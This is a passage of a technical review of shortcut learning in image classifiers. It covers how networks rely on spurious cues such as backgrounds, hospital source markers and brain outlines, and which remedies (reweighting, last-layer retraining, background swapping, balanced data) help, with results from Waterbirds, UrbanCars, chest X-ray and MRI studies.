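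*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can help simple linear classifiers that place the class border as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The proof assumes that extreme examples are fairly common. A large group then contains more of them than a small one, which can push the border too far toward the small group. Making the groups equal in size removes this imbalance. Neural networks are more complicated, so the proof doesn't show that discarding data will always help them.

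Unequal groups also arise without anyone planting them, for instance when disease rates differ between hospitals.

### Refitting only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found evidence that a network that misclassifies waterbirds in forests can still have learned what a waterbird looks like, but gives the background too much weight. They trained the same architecture on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each network on birds with backgrounds and on birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

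| Training pictures | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The third network had no exceptions in its training data and usually misclassified birds on misleading backgrounds. But it recognised birds shown without a background about as well as the other networks did. It had therefore learned, or kept from its ImageNet training, nearly everything it needed to tell the birds apart.

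The network in the last row trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned that forests go with landbirds. Yet it did no better on images with scenery than the network trained on the usual 95% match. Scenery can evidently confuse a network that was never trained to ignore it, so a low score on misleading backgrounds may not come entirely from the learned association. The fall from 91.9% to 38.4% as the match rises from 50% to 100% is better evidence of that association.

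Kirichenko and colleagues also report that the logits for a whole picture are roughly the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, as the log-odds formula predicts for independent cues. If the evidence does add up this way, changing the weights in the final sum could be enough to correct the balance between bird and background.

They tested this by keeping every layer of a trained network except the last, which turns internal features into logits. They trained a new last layer on validation pictures, with equal numbers from each group. To use more of the pictures, they did this ten times with different balanced selections and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% for group-robust training, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

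The original network used the bird but gave it too little weight relative to the background. It must have been using the bird, because it was right about three times in four even when the background was misleading. In the terms of *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, the new layer shows that the type of bird is decodable from the features, and the test on grey shows that the original network also uses it when there is no competing background.

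Pretraining on ImageNet may have made this easy, so a second experiment with small networks is useful. Kirichenko and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder picture, such as a car or a truck. The lower picture determined the label, and the digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. When the match was perfect, the networks relied on the digit and got none of the worst group right. A new last layer could still classify the lower picture when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but had more trouble with cars and trucks. When the digit and label differed in as few as 1% of the training images, a new last layer classified all three kinds of picture almost as well as a network trained without the upper digit.

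A network can therefore learn a cue from a few exceptions yet need far more of them to weight it properly. This supports the weak form of the claim about data and makes it more specific. The network can learn several useful cues from the same pictures, and the balance of the groups strongly affects how it combines them.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that refitting the last layer clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the new pictures were better balanced than the original training set. They varied the balance of both sets of pictures while keeping the number of pictures fixed. Some earlier experiments had suggested that refitting helps even when the new pictures are as unbalanced as the old ones. Hill and colleagues had expected to explain this by the features of each class collapsing to a single point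 during training, but they found no strong evidence of such a collapse in training of normal length.

Some versions of the method need no group labels and instead give more weight to the pictures on which the first network does badly. Hill and colleagues argue that these versions work because they balance the groups indirectly, since a network that relies on the background tends to fail on the exceptions.

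### Rare classes without a planted background

Refitting the last layer works less well when the network was trained on few examples of a whole class. Dablain, Jacobson and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, the set of tiny pictures in ten classes. They cut the classes to different sizes, stepping down from 5,000 pictures in the largest to 50 in the smallest. Accuracy averaged over the classes fell from 92.7% to 72.6%. Refitting the last layer on the full, balanced training set raised the average only to about 78.5%, recovering less than a third of the loss.

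The features themselves were therefore worse. To see how, Dablain and colleagues split each logit into the contributions of individual features (each feature times its weight in the last layer). They then counted how many of the largest contributions were needed to exceed the runner-up class's total score.

The two largest contributions were enough in over 90% of the training pictures for the four rarest classes, but in at most about 60% for the four most common. The largest contribution averaged 8.3 in the four rarest classes and 2.6 in the other six. The last layer's weights were too small to explain this difference, so most of it came from the features, which took unusually large values on pictures of rare classes.

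A prediction that depends on two large features fails more easily than one that depends on many small ones. In misclassified test pictures, many of the important features for rare classes had only about half their usual training value. Accuracy for the smallest class fell from 96.0% in training to 62.3% on new pictures, while accuracy for the largest fell only from 98.2% to 94.1%.

This fits Hackstein and Bender's argument that when a class has few pictures, some features will look perfectly predictive by chance. But Dablain and colleagues did not check whether the large features were spurious. A network trained on only 50 pictures of trucks may instead rely on two genuine truck features that not all trucks have.

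The comparison also changes both the class balance and the number of pictures. The reduced set has about 12,400 pictures, while the full one has 50,000, and a network trained on fewer pictures would do worse even if the classes were equal in size. Training on 12,400 pictures divided evenly among the classes would show how much of the decline comes from the imbalance. Another likely reason for the contrast with Waterbirds is that the Waterbirds networks started with features learned from ImageNet, while these networks probably had to learn all their features from the unbalanced pictures.

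### Two planted cues

Training on groups of equal size does not guarantee that a network stops using an association. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), on gender bias in image representations, makes this point in its title. One reason is that balancing applies only to labelled cues. Even if men and women in a training set are equally often blond, make-up, lighting or background may still differ with hair colour.

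In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to study what happens to the other cues. Each picture shows a car against a background, with a second object beside it. The network has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Urban cars usually appear in a street scene with an object such as a fire hydrant, and country cars in a rural scene with an object such as a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the pictures, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

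The next table gives accuracies in per cent, calculated from the published differences. The first column is an average across the groups, weighted by their share of the training set. The other columns cover pictures in which one or both cues conflict with the car.

| Training | Average | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
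| Subsampled to balance backgrounds | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Subsampled to balance objects | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Subsampled to balance both | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Last layer refitted, both balanced | 89.7 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 44.5 |

The log-odds formula explains the sharp fall in the first row. Each cue multiplies the odds of the class it supports by 19. When one cue supports the right answer and the other opposes it, they cancel, and the prediction depends on the car alone. When both oppose it, the evidence from the car has to outweigh odds of 361 to 1 against the right answer.

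Balancing the backgrounds made the second network about equally accurate whether or not the background conflicted with the car, as intended. But accuracy on images where only the object conflicted fell from 86.4% to 56.2%. Li and colleagues found the same trade-off with several other methods that used labels for one cue, and concluded that reducing reliance on one cue amplifies reliance on the other.

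Reliance on the object increased when measured by accuracy, but the network may not have given the object more weight. In the ordinary network, a matching background offset the misleading object in those pictures. Once the network ignores backgrounds, nothing offsets the object, so accuracy falls even if the object's weight is unchanged. Accuracy with both cues in conflict doubled from 28.4% to 56.8%, as one would expect if the background had lost its weight and the object's weight had stayed about the same.

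Other cases look more like real amplification. When Li and colleagues balanced the objects, the network still got only 30.7% right with both cues in conflict, although the object no longer had much effect. Either the network now relied more on the background, or it had learned less about cars, possibly because subsampling discards most of the pictures. The clearest case is CutMix, a general training method that pastes patches of one training picture into another. It lowered accuracy to 51.6% when the background conflicted and to 10.1% when both cues did, and the loss of a counterweight cannot explain the second figure.

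Removing a cue that the network learns early could give the other cues more weight, because it leaves more error for them to correct. Li and colleagues did find that the network relies on different cues at different times during ordinary training. After one pass through the data, its answers agreed with the background in 82.6% of the validation pictures and with the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were roughly 71%. A method that infers the groups from an early network's mistakes therefore detects a different cue depending on when in training those mistakes are measured.

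*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that there is still no theory of when fixing one cue amplifies another. It also restates the more basic limit that no method can identify the spurious cue from the images and labels alone, because two causal explanations can fit the same training data equally well and disagree about which cue will hold up elsewhere.

Imperfect group labels can be useful if they are close to the right ones. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on CelebA with groups based on lipstick and four irrelevant traits instead of gender. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct gender groups and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty on large weights. In UrbanCars, by contrast, the two cues are independent given the car, so labels for one don't help with the other.

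Balancing both cues at once makes accuracy more even, but the smallest groups are so small that subsampling leaves very few pictures, and average accuracy drops to 71.1%. Li and colleagues did better by creating new pictures with backgrounds and objects swapped between classes. They trained a separate last layer for each kind of change, and another small classifier to set the weight given to each layer. This network averaged 96.7%, and still scored 90.8% when both cues conflicted with the car.

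### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Reweighting, subsampling and refitting on balanced data all need some pictures that break the association, such as waterbirds on land. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) use a method called AutoBackSwap to create such pictures when they are missing.

They first mark which patches of a few hundred training pictures (287 for Waterbirds) belong to the object, and train a small network to do the same for the rest. A second network fills the hole left in each background where the object was removed. During training, the program resizes, moves and rotates each object and pastes it onto a background from a randomly chosen class. The method needs no background labels, because they assume that each class mostly has its own kind of background.

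The next table gives worst-group accuracy (%) on Waterbirds with and without the two small groups in the training set. The method by Chang and colleagues also changes foregrounds and backgrounds, but it uses exact outlines of the birds.

| Method | With the small groups | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Group-robust training | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| Last layer refitted | 90.7 | 15.1 |
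| Chang and colleagues | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| AutoBackSwap | over 92 | about 92 |

Without exceptions such as waterbirds on land, accuracy fell most for refitting the last layer. The network's features are probably good enough, since Kirichenko and colleagues had found that a network trained without exceptions still recognises birds on a grey background. But without exceptions, the background predicts the label as well as the bird does, so training the new layer does not favour the bird. AutoBackSwap creates thousands of exceptions, so its accuracy hardly depends on whether the original pictures contain any.

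The extra information comes from the people who marked the patches. They decided that the bird matters and the forest does not, which the class labels could not establish. The method therefore works only on spurious cues outside the object. It would not stop a classifier from relying on the yellow of a school bus. If the marked patches included a logo on top of the object, the method would copy the logo onto every new background.

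Waterbirds also suits AutoBackSwap unusually well, because its test pictures are cut-out birds on new backgrounds, made in much the same way as the pictures the method trains on. Roder and Schweighofer report that AutoBackSwap also beat earlier methods on dog pictures from an image generator and on a new set of vehicles. The quality of the filling mattered little, and even scrambled pixels often worked well.

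Large general-purpose models also have this problem. Without training on Waterbirds, CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%, and the language model Qwen3-VL, which the researchers prompted to ignore the background, reached 70.6%. Some of these errors may come from the labels, since the right answer depends on which species the dataset counts as waterbirds. CLIP was right on only 60.0% of all test pictures, and testing it on the same birds against plain grey would show how many of its errors are due to the backgrounds.

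## Medical scans: when the source of an image gives away the diagnosis

Unlike Waterbirds, where researchers planted the spurious cue, medical datasets can acquire one by accident. Developers often pool scans from several hospitals to get enough of them. If a disease is more common at one hospital than another, anything that reveals which hospital a scan came from becomes a cue for the disease.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this problem with chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

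| Hospital system | X-rays | With pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University | 3,807 | 1.0% |

Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labeling standard was also looser at Mount Sinai than at the other two, since an image counted as pneumonia if the radiologist's report mentioned the disease as a possibility.

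The odds of pneumonia were therefore about 0.52 to 1 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 to 1 at the NIH. In the log-odds formula, changing the source from the NIH to Mount Sinai multiplies the odds by 43, whatever the lungs look like.

### Telling where a picture came from

A network can use the source of an image only if it can recognise that source. Zech and colleagues trained a convolutional network to identify which hospital system an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the test images from the NIH, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network didn't need the token, because many other parts of the image were enough. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were individually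 sufficient to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

Images from a single hospital can also come from several sources. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards. The researchers later found that the two used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia rates differed here too, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

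Classifiers can also identify the source of ordinary photographs. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) introduced a game called "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier identifies the research collection a photograph belongs to. Classifiers did well, and researchers spent the next decade building larger and more varied collections. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the game with three of these: YFCC, from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, from the wider web. A network trained on a million pictures from each identified the right collection for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

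Twenty machine-learning researchers could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, but they averaged only 45.4% and none of them called the task easy.

As a check, Liu and He divided a single collection at random into three and trained a network to tell the parts apart. It could memorise a small training set but scored about 33% on new pictures, which is chance level. With the real collections, accuracy was still 78.1% after strong blurring and 68.4% after shrinking the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, so traces of file compression can't be the main explanation. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) identifies some of the differences in content. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and people, DataComp has the fewest different objects per picture, and both web collections contain more digital graphics.

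Liu and He also found that a network with only 7,000 weights, a tiny fraction of the usual number, scored 72.4%, so recognising the source doesn't take a powerful model. When they fitted only a linear probe to the activations of a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels, the probe scored 76.2%. Information about the source was therefore easy to read from a network that nobody had trained to recognise it. A disease classifier that starts from pretrained weights, as Zech's did, may have a usable source cue from the beginning.

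### What the hospital adds to the score

Medical studies usually report a classifier's AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the AUCs for Zech's pneumonia networks.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both pooled | Indiana |
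|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, yet it was hardly better than the single-hospital networks within either hospital. This is possible because the hospitals had different disease rates. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from the NIH, so 73% of the comparisons that make up the pooled AUC are between a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A classifier that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of these comparisons right. Zech and colleagues found that this rule, which ignores the image, has an AUC of 0.861.

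Suppose the network also wins all of these comparisons, and ranks patients within each hospital as well as the table shows. The pooled AUC should then be

$$0.731 + 0.184 \times 0.805 + 0.068 \times 0.733 \approx 0.929,$$

where 0.184 and 0.068 are the shares of comparisons within Mount Sinai and within the NIH. This is almost exactly the reported 0.931. The network must have separated the two hospitals nearly perfectly.

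A learned source cue explains only part of that separation. By the same arithmetic, the network trained only on Mount Sinai got roughly 90% of the comparisons between the hospitals right, and the one trained only on the NIH got roughly 80% right. Neither could have learned that one hospital has more pneumonia than the other, because each was trained on scans from only one. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, and this may have been visible in their lungs.

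The pooled figure would still mislead a hospital that wanted to use the network for screening. Zech and colleagues set the threshold on each test set so that the network caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. On the pooled images, it correctly cleared 70.6% of the patients without pneumonia, compared with 45.1% at Mount Sinai, 23.4% at the NIH, and 23.0% in Indiana.

To test the effect of disease rates directly, the researchers built five training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every set, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, but the rates at the individual hospitals varied from set to set. The next table also gives the AUC of a rule that uses only the hospital, which can be calculated from these rates if they are the same in the test images.

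| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the two training hospitals had equal disease rates, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from those hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better it did on new images from the training hospitals, regardless of which one had the higher rate. The number of images, the overall disease rate and the architecture stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the network relied on the hospital in proportion to how well the hospital predicted the label. Making the rates equal balances the groups, as reweighting does in Waterbirds.

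The figures for Indiana are less certain. They fall from 0.732 to as low as 0.641, which suggests that learning the hospital cue made the network worse at recognising pneumonia. But Indiana had only 39 cases, and the 95% confidence intervals (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730) overlap. In the most uneven sets, nearly all the pneumonia cases also came from one hospital, with its own patient population and labelling standard. That could have lowered accuracy elsewhere even if the network had ignored the source.

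### COVID-19 images from one collection, healthy lungs from another

In 2020, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Images of the new disease were scarce, so developers took positive cases from one collection and negative cases from another. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science department, calls this "worst-case confounding". In the log-odds formula, a source that appears in only one class has an infinite likelihood ratio, so a classifier that can identify the source needs no other evidence. Balancing the groups can't help, because neither collection contains exceptions that could be given more weight.

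*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this design. Its first dataset combined 112,120 NIH images, all without COVID-19, with 408 images that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites, most of them positive. Its second dataset was meant to be better because both the positive and negative images came from the region of Valencia in Spain, although from different collections and periods.

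DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from that dataset and 0.76 on images from the second. Networks trained on the second fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the first. The researchers describe the first drop as losing half of the predictive performance, which is right if one counts from the 0.5 of guessing. (The Allen School's account says that accuracy fell by half, but an AUC isn't an accuracy.)

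The regional dataset was therefore no safer. One reason may be the direction of the X-ray beam, which can pass through the chest from front to back or back to front. In the full Spanish collections, 58.1% of the COVID-19 images were front-to-back, compared with 4.7% of the others. In the first dataset, 26.0% of images in the collection with the COVID-19 cases were front-to-back, compared with 40.0% in the NIH collection. A network that learned from the Spanish images to associate front-to-back with COVID-19 would be using a cue that points slightly the wrong way in the first dataset.

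DeGrave and colleagues also considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so it didn't depend on having a large model. They also checked whether the labels meant different things, since published images probably show clear signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The drop remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19.

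To find out which cues the networks used, the researchers first made heatmaps with a variant of integrated gradients that compares each image with many reference images instead of a single blank one. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the left and right tokens, added arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm, none of which radiologists normally examine for COVID-19.

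Next, the researchers trained two image generators. One altered negative images to resemble the positive collection, and the other did the reverse. Applying both in turn had to restore the original image, which kept the generators from changing more than necessary. They made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed tokens and changed the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the class they had been changed to resemble. Because the generators had learned how the collections differ and changed several features at once, this result can't show how much each change contributed.

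Given the doubts about heatmaps, editing one part of an image at a time is better evidence of what a classifier relies on. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the tokens between a positive and a negative image. The log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from odds of about one in a million to even odds. For the positive image, they fell from 10.00 to 4.37. Both changes were larger than nearly all of those from swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive collection, raised the log-odds from −11.24 to −4.77.

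These edits show that the network relies on the tokens and on the patient's position, at least in the images tested. But none of the edits clearly changed the label. Swapping the token moved the negative image to the class border but not past it, so the network must have had other evidence that the image was negative. Some of that evidence may have come from the lungs and some from other traces of the source.

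The models probably did little harm to patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether the hospitals used it for patients or only for research.

### Alzheimer's disease and the outline of the brain

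Preparing the scans can also create a cue, even when they all come from one database. In *Pfungst and Clever Hans* (2025), Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues looked for such cues in brain scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative database. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic until Pfungst discovered that it was responding to people's unintended signals.) They used 990 MRI scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex.

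Researchers often skull-strip such scans, using a program that removes everything outside the brain and leaves a sharp artificial edge. Tinauer and colleagues trained the same small three-dimensional network on whole heads and on skull-stripped brains. They also made binarised versions, in which each point is black or white depending on whether it is brighter than a threshold. This removes the contrast between grey and white matter and any fine texture. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 50%. Thresholds are relative to the typical brightness of white matter.

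| Version of the scan | Whole head | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Original brightness | 71.1 | 81.6 |
| Binarised at 13.75% | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| Binarised at 27.5% | 72.7 | 79.6 |
| Binarised at 41.25% | 78.0 | 81.6 |

Accuracy varied by about four or five points between training runs, so the differences in the right-hand column are small by comparison. A network can evidently classify skull-stripped scans about equally well without any grey-matter texture. At the lowest threshold, little remains except the brain's volume and outline, and accuracy is still 78.1%.

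However, a network trained on the full images may rely on different cues, as with the background squares from Yale Faces B. Testing the ordinary skull-stripped network on scans with the texture removed would measure its reliance on texture directly. Tinauer and colleagues compared heatmaps instead. The heatmaps of the binarised, skull-stripped networks correlated moderately with those of the ordinary skull-stripped network (0.51 to 0.58), and most of the importance lay along the edge of the brain. The ordinary network may therefore still make some use of texture.

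The outline of the brain may be a legitimate cue, although Tinauer and colleagues call their finding a Clever Hans effect. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors already use brain volume as a marker. The outline would be spurious if the stripping program drew it differently in patients for some reason other than shrinkage. The whole-head network with the highest threshold is some evidence against this, because it reached 78.0% without any skull-stripping, although binarising also creates sharp edges. Stripping the same scans with a second program, or by hand, would be a better test. The network's accuracy should fall if it relies on quirks of the first program.

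The remaining ten-point advantage of ordinary skull-stripped scans over ordinary whole-head scans is also hard to interpret. Skull-stripping may help by adding a useful edge to the image or by removing distracting tissue, but the advantage may also arise because the researchers tuned the network's design for skull-stripped scans.

The source of the scans could matter here as well. Before the researchers selected matched groups, 31 of the 34 scans from one site came from patients, while 84 of the 92 from another came from healthy people. They matched the groups for age and sex but not for site. Binarising probably removes many traces of the scanner, so the site is unlikely to explain all the accuracy on binarised scans. It could still contribute to the results on ordinary scans.

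### What a test at another hospital can establish

The usual safeguard is to test a network on images from a hospital not used in its training. This can show that a high score doesn't carry over, as it did for COVID-19, but it can't establish the reason on its own, because patients, equipment and labelling standards may all differ between hospitals. The test also needs enough cases. Zech's single-hospital networks showed no significant drop in Indiana, but with 39 cases, the test could easily have missed a moderate drop.

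A classifier that does well on images from another hospital may still rely on spurious cues, because some cues are the same at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and the networks had AUCs of at least 0.94 on the other dataset. If men have COVID-19 more often than women in both datasets, a classifier can use sex as a cue in both. Zech and colleagues give a more worrying example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network trained to diagnose the condition may learn to detect the tube. It would do well on stored images from any hospital but miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

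In *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photographs from ISIC, a large public archive. Their better network had an AUC of 0.967 on held-out ISIC images and 0.798 on 25,849 images from a hospital in Modena, Italy. Despite this drop, they dispute earlier claims that networks succeed on ISIC by exploiting spurious cues such as rulers and ink marks. When they hid one medically relevant feature at a time, such as the lesion's border or colour, the AUC changed little, and they conclude that the remaining medical features were enough.

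That evidence is ambiguous, because spurious cues could also have made up for a hidden feature. Another of their experiments supports their claim better. They cropped each picture so that the lesion filled 80% of it, which should remove many of the rulers and marks, and the AUC was 0.972.

But cropping doesn't remove every trace of the source, and here the source helps predict the diagnosis. Bolelli and colleagues pooled two editions of the archive. Melanomas make up 17.8% of the 2019 images and 1.8% of the 2020 images, a difference as large as the ones Zech created on purpose. By the same arithmetic as before, a rule that used only the edition would have an AUC of about 0.75. The network's AUC of 0.967 may therefore partly reflect how well it tells the editions apart. Calculating the AUC separately for each edition would be an easy check.

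Collecting more images from the same sources wouldn't solve the problem, because each source's disease rate would stay the same. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) also warns that more data doesn't necessarily help, and recommends checking images before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that test whether a known cue, such as sharpness or contrast, separates positive images from negative ones. The networks detected both cues in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 collection, and neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. One of the three was from BIMCV, the Valencian project that supplied DeGrave's Spanish COVID-19 images. A collection that passes such a check can still introduce spurious cues if a developer combines its positive cases with negative ones from another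 source.

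## Shape, texture and colour: which cue is used when several would do

In the COVID-19 collections, cloudy lungs and the tokens in the corner of the picture both helped to predict the label. When several cues predict the label, the training data can leave open which one a network uses. Suppose two cues appear in every training picture of class A and in no others, and let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights that connect them to the logit of A. Because the cues always appear together, the loss depends only on $w_1 + w_2$. A network fits the data equally well whether it puts all the weight on either cue or divides it between them, so something other than the pictures and labels must determine how the weight is divided.

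### Two cues that always agree

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 pictures of simple objects, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They chose training sets of 4,900 pictures in which two of these properties always went together (every triangle might be red, for example), so either one predicted the label perfectly. After training two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, they fitted linear probes to the activations. The probes recovered colour better than shape when those two went together, and shape better than texture when those two did. In AlexNet, the property that the probes recovered less well was sometimes harder to recover than before training, even though it was fully predictive of the label.

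The order was the same in networks with random weights. A probe could recover colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, shape less well, and texture least well. This test takes little compute, and it predicted which cue the network would use after training.

Probes do not measure reliance, so Hermann and Lampinen tested for it in a second experiment, using lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of pictures. The first 16 digits carried an easy cue that can be computed with a single weighted sum. The other 16 carried a harder cue based on "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two digits is 1, so neither digit is informative by itself. The harder cue matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied the easy cue's match rate from 50% to 100%. They measured the network's reliance on each cue by testing it on data in which the other cue was uninformative.

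When the easy cue was useless, the network relied on the harder one, but it relied more on the easy cue by the time that cue matched 80% of the labels. By the log-odds formula, the easy cue at 80% multiplies the odds by 4 and the harder cue at 90% multiplies them by 9, so an ideal classifier would follow the harder cue whenever the two disagreed.

### What makes a cue easy

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, looked for the properties that make a network rely on one cue rather than another. They drew ten items on a black background: three shapes (triangle, square and plus), three textures (banded, blocky and wavy) and four coloured circles. Each of the 45 possible pairs of items was a class. They split the classes into nine datasets of five and trained an 18-layer convolutional network on each. Each item appeared in exactly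 one class per dataset, so either item in a picture was enough to identify the class.

They then tested the networks on all 45 pairs. If a network had learned "plus and red circle" as one class and "square and blue circle" as another, its classification of a picture with a plus and a blue circle showed which item it relied on. Networks relied more often on items that covered more pixels. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest items, the ranking reversed, and they found no strong preference for shape, texture or colour as such. Networks relied on the blue circle less often when the researchers varied its hue, shifted it towards green, or left it out of some training pictures.

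This seems to conflict with Hermann and Lampinen's fixed order of colour, shape and texture. In their pictures, one object had all three properties, so colour and texture covered the same area. Classifiers still relied on colour over texture, so area can't be the whole explanation. Wolff and Wolff's comparison of types is also imperfect, because a coloured circle has a shape as well as a colour.

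Another experiment by Wolff and Wolff shows that a network can rely on a tiny cue if it is consistent enough. Earlier researchers had added one pixel to pictures of handwritten digits, in a position that gave away the digit. When they removed the pixel after training, accuracy fell from 100% to 13%. Wolff and Wolff reproduced the effect, then trained networks only on the digits closest to the average for their class, and these networks could recognise digits without the pixel. Networks trained on ordinary handwriting relied on the pixel, despite the digit's much larger size, apparently because the pixel's position was fixed for each digit while the handwriting varied a lot.

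### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's *predictivity*, which is how often it gives the right label when used alone, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input and use it.

To vary a cue's reliability and loudness separately, they generated data from two hidden numbers, each serving as a cue. Each number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, so its sign gives the right label with probability $\Phi(\mu)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. They multiplied each number by a factor $a$ and added it to a 100-dimensional vector along its own random direction. Increasing $a$ makes the cue louder without changing its reliability.

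When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when that cue was less predictive, for instance when it was right 85% of the time and was 64 times as large as the other. The researchers compared each network with an ideal classifier for the same data, so they were measuring reliance beyond what the statistics justify. This excess reliance grew with the number of layers. Linear networks showed little of it, which makes sense because a linear classifier can cancel any rescaling by adjusting one weight.

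They also proved a result for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (units that set negative values to zero). Under several simplifying approximations, the output is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2.$$

Loudness can therefore make up for low predictivity. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.28, and one that is right 80% has a $\mu$ of 0.84, so the second needs to be only about 1.5 times as large to overtake the first. But the theorem gives the direction of the bias, not its size. Hermann and colleagues measure sensitivity by repeated derivatives, and the first eight are the same for both cues, so the bias could be very small. The simulations are better evidence that it matters.

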